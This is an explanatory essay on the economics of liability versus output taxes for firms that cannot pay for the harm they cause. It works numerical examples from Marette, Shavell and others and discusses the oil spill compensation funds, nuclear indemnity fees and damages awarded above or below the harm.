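Whether a firm can pay the penalty depends on the price, which depends on how much the other firm produces. At some penalties, such as 36 per unit, each firm is therefore solvent if the other limits its output and insolvent otherwise.

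| With a penalty of 36 per unit | Both firms solvent | Both firms insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Output of each firm | 31.1 | 33.3 |
| Price | 37.9 | 33.3 |
| Expected profit of each firm | 964 | 900 |
| Expected profit of a firm that switches alone | 963 | 895 |

If both firms plan to pay accident damages in full, the price is 37.9, which is high enough for them to do so. One of them could expand to 34.5 units and accept insolvency after an accident, but it would earn slightly less. If both expect to be insolvent after an accident, the price is only 33.3. One firm could become solvent by cutting its output to 29.9 units, which would raise the price to 36.8, but with fewer sales it would again earn less. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its output alone.

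Firms will plan to pay the penalty f only if staying solvent is at least as profitable as switching to a plan of not paying. A solvent firm that makes q units expects a profit of q², and would expect 0.81[(100 − q)/2]² if it switched. Taking square roots shows that it stays solvent as long as q is at least 0.45(100 − q), which means at least 31.03. Because a solvent firm makes (100 − 0.19f)/3 units, the highest penalty that firms will plan to pay is 36.3.

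For n firms, a highest willingness to pay of a, and a probability λ that a firm has no accident, Marette and colleagues give two limits:

f₁ = 2a / [(1 + √λ)(n + 1)]

f₂ = 2a / [(1 + √λ)(√λ(n − 1) + 2)].

Firms are always solvent when the penalty is below f₁ (35.1 in the example) and always insolvent when it is above f₂ (36.3). Between the two, either outcome is possible, and Marette and colleagues assume that firms settle on the more profitable one, in which they can pay. This assumption matters little here, because a cautious regulator could set the penalty just below 35.1 and lose only about 3 of welfare.

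### The best penalty is far below the harm

A penalty above 36.3, or about an eighth of the harm, has no effect on output. If the regulator can use only penalties, its best option is therefore to set the penalty just below 36.3.

| Policy | Total output | Price | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 66.7 | 33.3 | 644 |
| Penalty equal to the harm (300) | 66.7 | 33.3 | 644 |
| Best capped penalty (just under 36.3) | 62.1 | 37.9 | 743 |
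| Best tax (35.5) | 43 | 57 | 925 |

The tax and the capped penalty are almost the same amount per unit, but a firm always pays the tax and has only a 19% chance of paying the penalty, so the penalty reduces output only as much as a tax of 6.9 would.

Victims would not receive the full amount even if the penalty were not capped. With a penalty equal to the harm, expected harm is 3,800 and insolvent firms pay an average of 422. Capping the penalty lowers expected harm to 3,538 and raises the average payment to 428. Under the tax, expected harm is 2,451 and revenue is 1,527. In the model, payments to victims and payments to the government are equivalent for welfare, so victims do better under the tax only if the government passes the revenue on to them.

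The capped penalty does even less when accidents are rare. Suppose the chance of an accident is one in a thousand and the harm is 57,000 per unit, so expected harm is still 57. The best tax remains 35.5 and gives welfare of 925. The highest penalty that firms would plan to pay is now about 33, but they expect to pay only 0.03 per unit. Welfare is 645, which is hardly better than doing nothing.

### When to do nothing, tax or ban

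The best policy changes as the harm per unit, d, increases.

| Harm per unit in the example | Best policy | General condition |
|---|---|---|
| Below 175 | No intervention | d < a / [(1 − λ)(n + 1)] |
| 175 to 200 | Tax or penalty, equally good | Harm above that level, but firms can pay the best penalty |
| 200 to 526 | Tax | Firms cannot pay the best penalty, and (1 − λ)d < a |
| Above 526 | Ban | (1 − λ)d > a |

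If the harm is 100 per unit, expected harm is 19 and the best output is 81. The two firms make only 66.7, so any tax or penalty would move output further from the best level. Without intervention, they make the best output when the harm is 175 per unit.

Just above 175, output needs only a small push downwards. At a harm of 190, a tax of 4.15 or a penalty of 21.8 brings output to the best level, and firms can easily pay either. At 200, the penalty needed reaches the 36.3 limit. From there on the tax is better, because it can keep rising with the harm. The general formula for the tax, when it is positive, is

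t* = [(1 − λ)d(n + 1) − a] / n.

A ban is best when expected harm per unit exceeds the most that any buyer would pay, because then no unit is worth making. In the example, this happens when harm reaches 526. The formula then gives a tax of 100, which reduces output to zero, so a ban adds nothing to a correctly set tax.

If the regulator can use only penalties, a ban becomes the better choice at a much lower level of harm, 363. At a harm of 400, the capped penalty leads to welfare of −437, so banning the product is an improvement. But a tax of 64 would keep the 24 units that are still worth making, which a ban would eliminate, and welfare would be 288.

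### Market power and the number of firms

Market power affects the comparison because firms with more of it restrict output further even without a tax or liability. They also earn more, so they can pay larger penalties. In the next table, the harm stays at 300 and the number of firms varies.

| Number of firms | Best tax | Best capped penalty | Welfare with full damages | Welfare with capped penalty | Welfare with tax |
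|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 52.6 | 900 | 923 | 925 |
| 2 | 35.5 | 36.3 | 644 | 743 | 925 |
| 5 | 48.4 | 18.8 | 111 | 227 | 925 |
| 10 | 52.7 | 10.4 | −223 | −139 | 925 |

The choice between liability and an output tax hardly matters for a monopolist. A monopolist produces only 50 units without intervention, and it can pay a penalty large enough to reduce its output to 45. With ten firms, competition removes most of the profit they could use to pay a penalty. A ban would then be better than any penalty, even though 43 units are still worth making.

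As the number of firms grows without limit, the capped penalty approaches zero and the tax approaches the expected harm per unit, which is 57. Marette and colleagues write that the tax approaches d, the full harm per unit, but their formula gives (1 − λ)d.

The argument for leaving a concentrated industry alone predates this model. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (Polinsky and Rogerson, 1983) studies products whose buyers underestimate the danger. It finds that strict liability is best when firms have no market power, but a negligence rule is better when they have enough of it, and no liability may be best when they have still more. *Environmental Regulation, Market Power, and Socially Responsible Firms* (Borsenberger, Cremer and colleagues, 2026) shows that an emissions tax can lower welfare when firms already produce too little. In the example, a tax of 57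 on the two firms would lower welfare in the same way, by cutting output to 28.7.

Market power is a poor substitute for policy when care matters, because it never fully offsets the problem of limited assets, as van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) prove in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*. A firm with market power that can pay for the worst accident takes the right amount of care but charges too much. If its price is right, the firm cannot pay for the worst accident and takes too little care.

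Liability can also change the number of firms. In van ’t Veld and colleagues’ model, if large firms have no cost advantage in production or safety, only the smallest firms survive once liability applies, because they leave the most harm unpaid. Liability would then push an industry towards the bottom of the table, where penalties work worst. Van ’t Veld and colleagues report that single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, after Congress had tightened liability for oil spills. Firms could have reorganised for other reasons over those eleven years, so this evidence is only suggestive.

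Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, explains that stricter liability can attract new firms even when every firm can pay damages in full. If liability raises the cost of the last unit a firm makes by more than it raises the firm's average cost, each firm's most economical size shrinks, which can leave room for more firms. The growth in small firms that Ringleb and Wiggins found may therefore have had little to do with avoiding payment.

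The best tax also depends on whether firms can freely enter the market. *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure* finds that, when the number of firms can change, the best emission tax may exceed the harm done by an extra unit. A lower tax combined with a licence fee for each firm can do better than the higher tax alone.

### When firms can change the risk

Marette and colleagues hold the chance of an accident fixed, which favours the tax, since a flat charge per unit gives a firm no reason to be careful. They also sketch a version in which firms can spend money to reduce the risk, and the regulator requires the right level of care and uses the tax to control output. If an accident causes a harm of 300, cutting its chance by one percentage point prevents 3 of expected harm per unit, so the regulator should require any such improvement that costs less than 3 per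 unit. This works only if the regulator can observe care and knows what it costs.

Hamilton reaches nearly the opposite ranking. In his model, competitive firms choose both output and safety, can enter or leave the industry, and can always pay damages. Strict liability then leads to the best outcome in every respect, while a tax on output combined with a separate charge for risk fails in the long run.

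Taxing both output and risk fails because it charges the firm twice for the same harm. Suppose a firm makes 10 units and has a 19% chance of an accident, which would do 300 of harm per unit. Its expected harm is 570. One more unit adds 57 to expected harm, so the output tax is 57 per unit and the firm pays 570. One more percentage point of risk adds 30, so the risk charge is 30 per point and the firm pays another 570. Each rate gives the right incentive by itself, but the firm pays 1,140 in total, so too few firms stay in business. A single bill equal to the firm's expected harm would avoid this if the regulator could adjust it to each firm's care. Liability makes this adjustment automatically, because a safer firm pays damages less often.

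Hamilton also shows that a fine on accidents is enough if harm is proportional to output, as it is in the model of Marette and colleagues. Their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about whether firms can pay. Hamilton's firm would need 3,000 to pay the fine after an accident. If it had only its revenue from 10 units, the fine would lose most of its effect and would no longer be better than the tax.

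Firms can also reduce harm after an accident by cleaning up. Polinsky and Shavell (1992), in *Optimal Cleanup and Liability after Environmentally Harmful Discharges*, conclude that the best rule makes firms responsible for cleanup and strictly liable for any harm that remains. Firms then take the right precautions and clean up properly, and customers buy the right amount. Under a negligence rule, customers again buy too much.

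Cleanup can reverse the ranking in the two-firm example if the firms have ample outside assets. Suppose that spending 100 per unit after an accident would reduce the harm from 300 to 50. Strict liability would lead such firms to clean up, since this would cost them 150 per unit instead of 300. Expected social cost would fall to 28.5 per unit, and welfare would be about 2,272. With the tax alone, welfare stays at 925 because a firm that has already paid its tax has no reason to clean up. However, an insolvent firm would not clean up under liability either, and a government could pay for the work itself.

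### When the regulator misjudges the harm

Shavell emphasises that a tax, unlike liability, requires an estimate of expected harm. Marette and colleagues accept that liability is useful for harm that nobody could predict, but add that regulators would then have to ensure firms have enough assets or insurance to pay.

In the example, the tax gives higher welfare than the best capped penalty even if the regulator's estimate of expected harm is wrong by about a third in either direction. True expected harm is 57 per unit. If the regulator estimates it at e, the tax brings output to 100 − e, as long as e is above 33.3. The tax does better for estimates between about 38 and 76.

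The range is wider if the alternative is ordinary liability for the full harm, under which the firms are insolvent. The tax is then better for any estimate of expected harm between 33 and 81. An estimate below 33 leads to no tax, so the result is the same as under ordinary liability. Only a large overestimate makes the tax worse than liability. If the regulator estimates expected harm at 85.5, which is 50% above the true figure, the tax is 78 and welfare falls to 518.

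An error of a third would be large for familiar accidents with long records, but regulators could easily be wrong by much more about rare accidents. Liability is also least effective for rare accidents, so a regulator that deliberately sets a low tax on them takes little risk of making things worse.

### When harm is not proportional to output

The model assumes that doubling output doubles expected harm. Daughety and Reinganum (2016), in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*, note that economists make this assumption for convenience and that it has no obvious physical basis. They give examples from food safety, medicines and the environment in which each additional unit does more harm than the one before. For harm to a product's own customers, they find that the number of competing firms and the liability rule both affect product safety when harm grows faster than output, but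 that neither does when harm is proportional to output.

The difficulty with an output tax is choosing the rate. Suppose a firm that makes q units causes expected harm of q². Ten units cause 100 of harm and eleven cause 121, so the average harm is about 10 per unit, but the eleventh unit adds 21. A tax based on the average would be far too low. Large firms would also need to pay a higher rate than small ones, because one firm making 20 units causes 400 of harm, while two firms making 10 each cause 200 in total.

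At the other extreme, an accident may do the same harm however much a firm has produced. Marette and colleagues point out that firms would still be unable to pay for that harm. But a tax per unit would discourage useful output without reducing the harm, unless it drove firms out of business. A fixed fee for operating would suit such a risk better.

### Insurance and other assets

The firms in the model have no insurance. Judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy it, so a government would have to require it, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out.

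Compulsory insurance would remove much of the tax's advantage in the example. If each firm had to insure against the full harm of 300, a fair premium would be 57 per unit, which the firm would pay whether or not it had an accident, just as it would a tax. With two firms, output would be 28.7 and welfare 822. This is better than the capped penalty but worse than the best tax, because the firms have market power and would now produce too little. With ten firms, welfare would be 917. In the two-firm case, a court that limited damages to 187 per unit would lower the premium to 35.5, exactly matching the best tax. As Marette and colleagues acknowledge, insurance fails if an accident would also bankrupt the insurers, so the tax keeps its advantage for uninsurable harm.

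Firms may also have more or less to lose than the model assumes. An established company could lose its equipment and future earnings as well as this year's profit, which raises its payment limit. But van ’t Veld and colleagues argue that a company facing possible bankruptcy should immediately pay out its profits as dividends, since anything it keeps could go to victims. That would leave less for a penalty than Marette and colleagues assume.

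Firms' lack of money can be a problem for an output tax too. In the example, each firm owes 763 in tax before it has sold anything, so a firm without savings must borrow. The economist Tirole finds that the weaker firms' finances are, the less closely taxes should follow the harm.

The international rules for oil spills combine liability with a charge much like an output tax. Shipowners are strictly liable up to a limit and must carry insurance. A fund pays further compensation, and oil companies finance it through contributions based on quantities of oil. When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the conventions capped total compensation at about €172 million, against an estimated cost of €1,100 million. Marette and colleagues want the fund strengthened. If contributions only have to cover capped payments, they will be too low to reflect the full harm, even though the companies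 could probably afford more.

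## What does an output tax miss, and can it be combined with liability?

Oil companies pay the international spill funds the same contribution per tonne whether a sound tanker or a failing one delivered the oil. Charging a uniform rate is no drawback in the model of Marette and colleagues, because every firm there poses the same risk and cannot change it. Shavell's 2010 paper drops these assumptions in two models, one in which some firms are more dangerous than others and another in which firms can take precautions. In both, a tax on output gives firms worse incentives than liability does if victims sue often enough.

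### One rate for safe and dangerous firms

The expected harm from shipping oil depends on factors such as the strength of the tanker's hull and how much fishing and tourism a spill would disrupt. Shavell assumes that a tax office cannot adjust the tax for these factors, so it charges everyone the same amount per unit of output.

Let z be a firm's output, b(z) its benefit from that output and r its expected harm per unit, which differs between firms. Each firm should expand until the benefit of one more unit equals its expected harm, so that b′(z) = r. Under a tax of t per unit, it expands only until b′(z) = t. Safe and dangerous firms with the same benefits therefore produce the same amount, and the best tax rate is the average of r.

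Suppose that for every firm, the benefit of one more unit is 100 − z, where z is the firm's output. Half the firms are safe, with an expected harm of 20 per unit, and half are dangerous, with an expected harm of 80. The safe firms should make 80 units each and the dangerous ones 20. A tax at the average rate of 50 leads them all to make 50, which is 30 too few for the safe firms and 30 too many for the dangerous ones.

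Strict liability doesn't require anyone to know r. Dangerous firms cause more harm and so expect to pay more. But in this model victims sue only with probability q, so each firm raises output until b′(z) = qr and produces too much. The table assumes that victims sue half the time. Welfare is the benefit minus the expected harm, averaged over the two kinds of firm.

| Policy | Output of a safe firm | Output of a dangerous firm | Welfare |
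|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 80 | 20 | 1,700 |
| No intervention | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Tax of 50 | 50 | 50 | 1,250 |
| Liability | 90 | 60 | 1,275 |
| Liability and a tax of 25 | 65 | 35 | 1,588 |

Liability is slightly better than the tax in this example. Liability would have no effect if victims never sued, and the tax would then be better, but liability would lead to the ideal output if victims always sued. Welfare under liability rises steadily with the probability of suit, so there is always a threshold probability, 49% in this example, above which liability is better.

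The threshold depends on how much firms differ. When the benefit of an extra unit falls in a straight line, as it does here, the threshold is

q* = 1 − √(variance of r / mean of r²).

If the expected harms were 45 and 55 instead of 20 and 80, the average tax would be nearly right for everyone, and liability would be better only if victims sued more than 90% of the time.

Shavell conjectures that taxes may be better for pollution of the atmosphere or large bodies of water. A unit of such pollution may do about the same harm whoever emits it, and victims can rarely prove where it came from. For most other harms, including oil spills and crane accidents, he expects liability to be better. A longer companion paper, *Corrective Taxation versus Liability as a Solution to the Problem of Harmful Externalities* (Shavell 2011), adds that liability has lower administrative costs because courts become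 involved only when harm occurs, while a tax office has to deal with every firm all the time.

Neither paper measures how much firms differ or how often victims sue, so the conjecture about most other harms remains a judgement. The administrative argument is also weaker than it seems for very large accidents. These are often rare, so courts hear few cases, but firms are least able to pay for them.

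### Using both at once

A government can also tax output and keep liability. Shavell shows that a firm that loses in court should then still pay for the whole harm, and that the tax should only make up for the cases in which nobody sues. In the example, the best tax is 25 per unit. On top of this, a safe firm expects to pay 10 per unit in damages and a dangerous firm 40. The welfare loss relative to the ideal is about 112, compared with 450 under the tax alone and 425 under liability alone.

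Relying more on the tax would be a mistake, because only damages depend on how dangerous a firm is. Suppose courts set damages at half the harm and the tax rose to 37.5. Firms would pay the same on average, but the difference between what safe and dangerous firms pay would shrink from 30 to 15 per unit. The welfare loss would rise to 253.

Adding liability to the full tax of 50 would also be a mistake, because firms would expect to pay an average of 75 per unit for an average harm of 50. Shavell proves that the tax in a combined system should be positive and, under a condition on the shape of b(z), lower than the average expected harm. Even the best combination overcharges safe firms, which in the example pay 35 per unit for 20 of expected harm.

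### Precautions that a tax ignores

In Shavell's other model, all firms are alike but can choose precautions, such as training a tanker's crew, installing sonar or hiring a pilot boat. He assumes that the tax does not depend on these choices, either because checking them would cost too much or because firms make them after the tax is due. Firms therefore take no precautions. The best tax equals the expected harm from a firm that takes none, and it leads firms to produce the right amount given that lack of precautions.

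In the running example, the best flat tax is therefore 100 per batch. Firms skip the precaution because it costs 20 and would not reduce the tax. Even a firm that already has the precaution in place shuts down if its batch earns 90, rather than pay the tax of 100, although the batch would cost society only 70.

A lower flat rate can instead lead the firm to produce when the harm exceeds the benefit. If the tax is 50, the expected harm from a careful firm, the firm still skips the precaution but now makes the batch. It earns 90 before tax and causes expected harm of 100, leaving society 10 worse off.

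A tax of 50 with verified precaution and 100 without it avoids both problems, because the firm then takes the precaution and still makes the batch. Checking is worthwhile if it costs less than 30 per batch, since the precaution lowers social cost by that amount. Instead of inspecting every firm, the tax office could charge 100 by default and give the lower rate to firms that prove they took the precaution, which they would do if the proof cost them less than 30.

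Liability encourages the precaution without any inspection, but only if victims sue often enough. The precaution reduces expected harm by 50, so it saves the firm 50q in expected damages. The firm buys it when q is at least 40%.

Suppose there are 150 possible batches, with earnings spread evenly between 0 and 150. Under the flat tax of 100, firms make the best 50 batches and society gains 1,250. Under liability with a 40% chance of suit, firms take the precaution and expect to pay 40 per batch in total. They make 110 batches, including 30 that are not worth making, but society gains 2,750. At 39%, they skip the precaution and make 111 batches, and society loses about 610. In this example, liability therefore does better than the tax only if the chance of suit is at least 40%. The change is abrupt because firms either take the precaution or don't. When firms can choose any level of care,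 welfare changes gradually with the chance of suit.

Here too Shavell finds that full liability should stay in place and that the tax should equal the expected harm for which nobody sues. The formula is

t = (1 − q)r,

where r is the expected harm per unit at the level of care that firms choose under liability. With q at 40%, the tax is 60% of 50, or 30. Firms then face a total cost of 70 per batch and make exactly the 80 batches that are worth making, for a gain of 3,200. In the general model the result falls somewhat short of the ideal. The tax corrects output but does nothing for care, which stays too low because firms still expect to pay for only part of the harm.

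### Replacing the chance of suit with the share a firm can pay

In both models, expected damages fall short only because some injurers escape suit. Shavell mentions limited assets in a footnote and leaves them out for simplicity. In one simple case, however, the results carry over. If every accident does the same harm h and a firm has assets A, smaller than h, the firm pays the fraction A/h of the harm each time. A firm whose victims sue with probability q pays the fraction q on average. Both firms have the same incentives to make accidents rarer, so A/h can take the place of q. The tax then equals the expected harm that the firm would leave unpaid:

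t = p(x)(h − A).

In the running example, h is 1,000 and a firm takes the precaution if A/h is at least 40%, so a firm with assets of 500 takes it. The firm spends 20 on the precaution and expects to pay 25 in damages, so it bears 45 of the social cost of 70. Without a tax, it would make a batch that earns 60, at a net loss to society of 10. A tax of 25, which is 5% of the unpaid 500, makes the firm bear the full 70.

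A firm with assets of 300 skips the precaution and leaves 700 in damages unpaid in 10% of cases, so a tax of 70 covers the expected shortfall. With the 30 it expects to pay in damages, the firm's total cost is 100 per batch. That is the right charge for a careless firm, and it stops the firm from making a batch that earns 90. But the firm still has no reason to take the precaution that would have made the batch worthwhile. The outcome is the same as under the flat tax of 100, except that society also pays for the lawsuits.

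The right tax depends on a firm's assets. A firm with 1,000 should pay none. A uniform tax of 25 would raise its cost to 95, and it would turn down a batch that earns 90. Taxing firms according to their assets requires the tax office to know what they own, which may be difficult, but it also gives firms with few assets a reason to increase what they can pay in damages. The firm with 300 could lower its cost per batch from 100 to 70 by raising its payment limit to 400, for example by leaving more money in the company or posting a bond. Under liability alone, it has an incentive to keep its assets low.

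### Where the replacement fails

The fraction A/h is a poor guide to a firm's incentive to take care when care reduces the size of an accident. The firm with assets of 600 turned down a containment system costing 50, which would have cut the harm from 5,000 to 200 in an accident with a 10% chance. Without the system, A/h is 12%. A rich firm whose victims sued 12% of the time would expect to pay 60 without the system and 2.4 with it, so it would buy the system. The firm with 600 would save only 40, less than the system costs, because it can pay the remaining 200 in full. A tax on the unpaid harm would not lead it to buy the system unless the tax office reduced the tax for firms that install it.

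The replacement also fails when output grows and assets do not. A firm whose victims sue half the time expects to pay half the harm from each batch, however many it makes, but a firm with 500 in assets can lose them only once. Suppose each batch made with care has an independent 5% chance of an accident. The first batch adds 25 to the second firm's expected payment, but the tenth adds less than 16, because the firm may already have lost everything. A tax of 25 per batch would therefore be too low for a firm making ten batches.

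The firm with 500 in assets also takes less care when it produces more. It takes the precaution when it makes up to three batches a year. At four batches, the precaution would cost 80 and lower the chance of at least one accident from 34.4% to 18.5%. This would save the firm only 79 in expected damages, so it stops taking the precaution.

Paying the tax reduces a firm's assets. A firm with 405 would take the precaution under liability alone, since 5% of 405 is slightly more than 20. If it first had to pay a tax of about 30 on the harm it could not cover, it would have 375 left. The precaution would then save it less than 19, so the firm would skip it. For firms near the threshold, a tax meant to correct output can therefore remove the incentive to take care that liability had provided.

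### Pairing the tax with negligence

Negligence may combine better with a tax than strict liability does, because it induces firms to take care at lower levels of assets. A careful firm pays no damages under negligence, so the tax must cover all of its expected harm. In the running example, that tax is 50.

A firm with assets of 300 that pays this tax has 250 left. If it is careless, it expects to lose 25 in damages, so it spends 20 on the precaution. Its total cost is 70, which equals the social cost. Combining the tax with liability works for any firm with assets of at least 250, and every such firm owes the same tax, so the tax office doesn't need to know what each firm owns.

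| Policy | Firm with 500: precaution? | Firm's cost per batch | Firm with 300: precaution? | Firm's cost per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | Yes | 45 | No | 30 |
| Strict liability and a tax on unpaid harm | Yes | 70 | No | 100 |
| Flat tax of 100 | No | 100 | No | 100 |
| Negligence and a tax of 50 | Yes | 70 | Yes | 70 |
| Tax of 50 or 100, depending on care | Yes | 70 | Yes | 70 |

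The figures for strict liability with a tax leave out the small effect of the tax on the firm's assets.

Combining an output tax with negligence liability has drawbacks. A court has to know which precautions are worth taking, and if it sometimes finds careful firms negligent, those firms pay twice for the same harm, once through the tax and again in damages. Careful firms also pay the same tax rate whether they are inherently safe or dangerous, which is the problem that arises in Shavell's model of firms that differ. The combination therefore suits industries where firms with the same precautions pose similar risks. Where their risks differ, strict liability has the advantage of charging the more dangerous firms more, as long as they have the money.

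### Contributions to the oil spill funds

The international system for oil spills resembles Shavell's combination, since it mixes shipowners' liability with a levy on oil. The system began after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off south-west England in 1967. With its later additions, it makes up to $1 billion available, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The full amount is available only in countries that have joined a supplementary fund, which had 33 members in November 2025, compared with 122 in the main fund.

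The IOPC Funds cover pollution from persistent oil carried by tankers. They could not pay when a container ship hit the tanker *Stena Immaculate* off the English coast in March 2025, because the tanker was reportedly carrying jet fuel, which does not count as persistent according to Marine Link's *IOPC Funds Not Relevant to Stena Immaculate Collision*.

Companies and other bodies contribute if they receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. The member states decide how much money the main fund needs and set the rate by dividing that amount by the total tonnage that all contributors received (IOPC Funds, 2025). In November 2025 they decided to collect £8 million for administration and smaller claims, and £26.5 million for three larger spills. The four resulting rates add up to about 2.4 pence per tonne, so a company that had received a million tonnes in each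 of the relevant years owed roughly £23,600.

Most of this money is for accidents that have already happened. For a large spill, each company pays according to the oil it received in the year before the accident. In March 2026, contributors were still paying for the tanker *Bow Jubail*'s June 2018 spill, based on their 2017 receipts. They could not reduce that bill by importing less oil in 2026. A company can foresee that this year's imports will raise its share of the cost of next year's spills, so the levy puts a price on output. But that price reflects only the compensation the funds expect to pay, which is capped, and the funds return any surplus. After the *Erika* spill of 1999, they collected £118 million and returned £51.2 million.

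This arrangement largely avoids the judgment-proof problem, even though contributors pay afterwards, because each share is so small that hardly any contributor would struggle to pay it. But such small shares also give contributors almost no incentive to take care. A company that receives a million tonnes a year accounts for less than a thousandth of the total, so it bears less than a thousandth of what the fund pays for a spill from a ship it chose. The rate per tonne is also the same whatever the ship's hull, crew or route.

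Any financial reward for care therefore has to come from the shipowner's liability and insurance. Under Shavell's result, injurers should pay in full, up to what they can afford, before a tax takes over. But under the treaties, a shipowner's liability normally stops at the legal limit even if the owner could pay more. Shipowners and cargo interests also seem to treat the division of costs as a question of fairness between two industries. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* reports an agreement between the main fund and the shipowners' insurers to take corrective measures if either side has borne more than 60% of the cost of claims. A review was due in 2026.

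Governments are about to extend the same design to other dangerous cargoes. A treaty covering more than 2,000 substances, including chemicals and liquefied gas, will take effect in November 2027, according to Marine Link's *IMO treaty on Hazardous and Noxious Cargo to Enter into Force* (2026). Shipowners will again be strictly liable up to a limit, and cargo receivers will pay into a fund after an accident, with total compensation capped at about $360 million per accident.

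### Fees for nuclear plants

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what the owner of an American nuclear plant could owe the public after an accident. The government promised to indemnify owners by paying claims above the private insurance they had to carry. Owners pay a fee for this indemnity, based on the size of their plant.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, still publishes the rates in *§ 140.7 Fees*. The yearly charge is $6 to $30 per thousand kilowatts of heat that the licence allows the reactor to produce, depending on how much harm the government has agreed to cover. At the top rate, the charge for a reactor licensed for 3 million kilowatts would be $90,000 a year for $400 million to $500 million of cover.

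Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that the only form of care such a fee could have encouraged is choosing a smaller reactor at the design stage. The fee also isn't quite a tax on output, because a plant pays the same whether it runs at half or full power. It can therefore affect only how large a plant to build and whether to keep its licence.

For large power plants the fee now matters little, because other owners have taken over the government's role. The rule defines these plants' liability limit as the private protection available to them, so the government seems to have little or nothing left to indemnify. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site buys $500 million of insurance, at an average premium of about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. If an accident does more harm than that insurance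 covers, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The insurance and the owners' contributions together come to about $15.5 billion.

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm. Insurance pays the first $500 million, and owners pay the rest at $100 million for each of the 95 reactors in the pool, including the one that had the accident. That reactor's owner therefore bears about 1% of the harm above the insured amount, and a precaution that prevented $1 million of that harm in expectation would save the owner about $10,500. Owners have other reasons to be careful, since an accident can destroy their plant and the NRC regulates safety directly, but this charge adds almost nothing to them.

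The pool deals better with the risk that owners cannot pay. *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (2026), published in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, requires owners to show every year that they could pay their share, for example with a bond, a letter of credit or proof of sufficient cash flow. If an owner still fails to pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a claim on its property.

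The same regulations show that a simple formula can reflect more than size. Smaller reactors must carry cover of $185 per kilowatt of heat, within set limits, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with the number of people living nearby. A reactor of 100,000 kilowatts needs $18.5 million of cover in a remote place and $37 million in a densely populated one. Shavell expects a tax to leave out the number of people exposed, among other things, but this formula includes it using little more than census data. Care is harder to include, because the regulator has to find out how each plant operates.

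Trout proposes to price AI developers' care by surveying experts. The government would ask outside experts and the firms themselves how likely various disasters are, and base each firm's fee on the answers. Firms would want to understate their own risk, so the government could ignore a firm's answer when calculating that firm's fee. To encourage honesty, it would pay more for answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. The method depends on most respondents being honest and on experts being able to tell careful firms from careless ones, and Trout accepts that it needs more testing. It would also only partly solve Shavell's timing problem, because the government would fix the fee scale between surveys, perhaps for a year at a time. A firm that became careless just after a survey might not pay for it until the next one.

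## Can damages above or below the harm make up for missing assets?

A tax or fee requires the government to price a risk before any accident happens. A court could instead keep ordinary liability and change only how much it awards after an accident. Raising an award that a firm already can't pay in full won't make it pay more. But a firm that can't pay for its worst accidents may also cause smaller ones that it could pay for several times over, and it would pay more if courts raised the awards for those.

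Boyd and Ingberman (1994), in *Noncompensatory Damages and Potential Insolvency*, proposed damages above the harm for judgment-proof injurers whose care makes accidents less likely, and damages below the harm for those whose care makes accidents less severe. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan credit them with first drawing this distinction for judgment-proof injurers.

### Charging more for small accidents

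Suppose an accident in the running example causes harm of either 100 or 900, with equal chance, and the firm has assets of 600. The precaution still costs 20 and cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%, reducing small and large accidents in the same proportion. The mean harm is 500, so the precaution lowers expected harm from 50 to 25 and social cost from 50 to 45.

If damages equal the harm, the firm pays 100 for a small accident and 600 for a large one, an average of 350. The precaution saves the firm 5% of 350, or 17.50, which is too little for the firm to buy it. If the court instead orders 400 for a small accident, the average payment rises to 500 and the precaution saves 25, so the firm buys it. The firm's total cost is then 45, the same as the social cost, so it makes only the batches that are worth making. With damages equal to the harm, it would have skipped the precaution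 and made any batch that earned more than 35.

The firm overpays for small accidents to make up for what it can't pay after large ones. Lewis and Sappington's *Using decoupling and deep pockets to mitigate judgment-proof problems* (1999) takes a similar approach, in which the penalty need not match the actual harm.

The right award is hard to set because it depends on what the firm owns. For a small accident, a firm with 900 or more should pay only the harm of 100, a firm with 800 should pay 200, and a firm with 700 should pay 300. The poorer the firm, the more it owes for the same accident, which Dari Mattiacci and de Geest call an "undeep-pocket rule". If a court ordered a firm with 900 to pay 400, the firm's cost per batch would rise to 52.50, and it would turn down a batch that earned 50, even though the batch was worth making.

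### Why assets must reach the mean harm

Let t be the firm's assets, h the harm in a given accident and D(h) the damages that the court orders. The firm pays D(h) or t, whichever is smaller. It never pays more than t, so its average payment can't exceed t either. To bear the full risk, it has to pay the mean harm E(h) on average. Damages can therefore correct its incentives completely only if

t ≥ E(h).

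This holds however the court varies its awards. A firm with 450 in the example pays at most 450 per accident, 50 less than the mean harm. Higher damages still improve its behaviour. If every accident costs the firm 450, the precaution saves it 22.50, so it buys the precaution. Under ordinary damages, the saving would be less than 14. But the firm's cost per batch is then 42.50 instead of 45, so it produces slightly too much.

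In the original running example, every accident does 1,000 of harm, so the mean harm is also 1,000. A firm with assets below 1,000 has no smaller accidents for which it could pay more than the harm.

The condition is stricter when injurers sometimes escape suit. If victims succeed in suing with probability q, damages must average E(h)/q, and the firm's assets must be at least that much. *Tort Damages* (Arlen 1998), a survey of the economics of compensation, cites an estimate that the authorities can trace the source of a substantial oil spill only 60% of the time. At that rate, a firm with a mean harm of 500 would need assets of at least 833.

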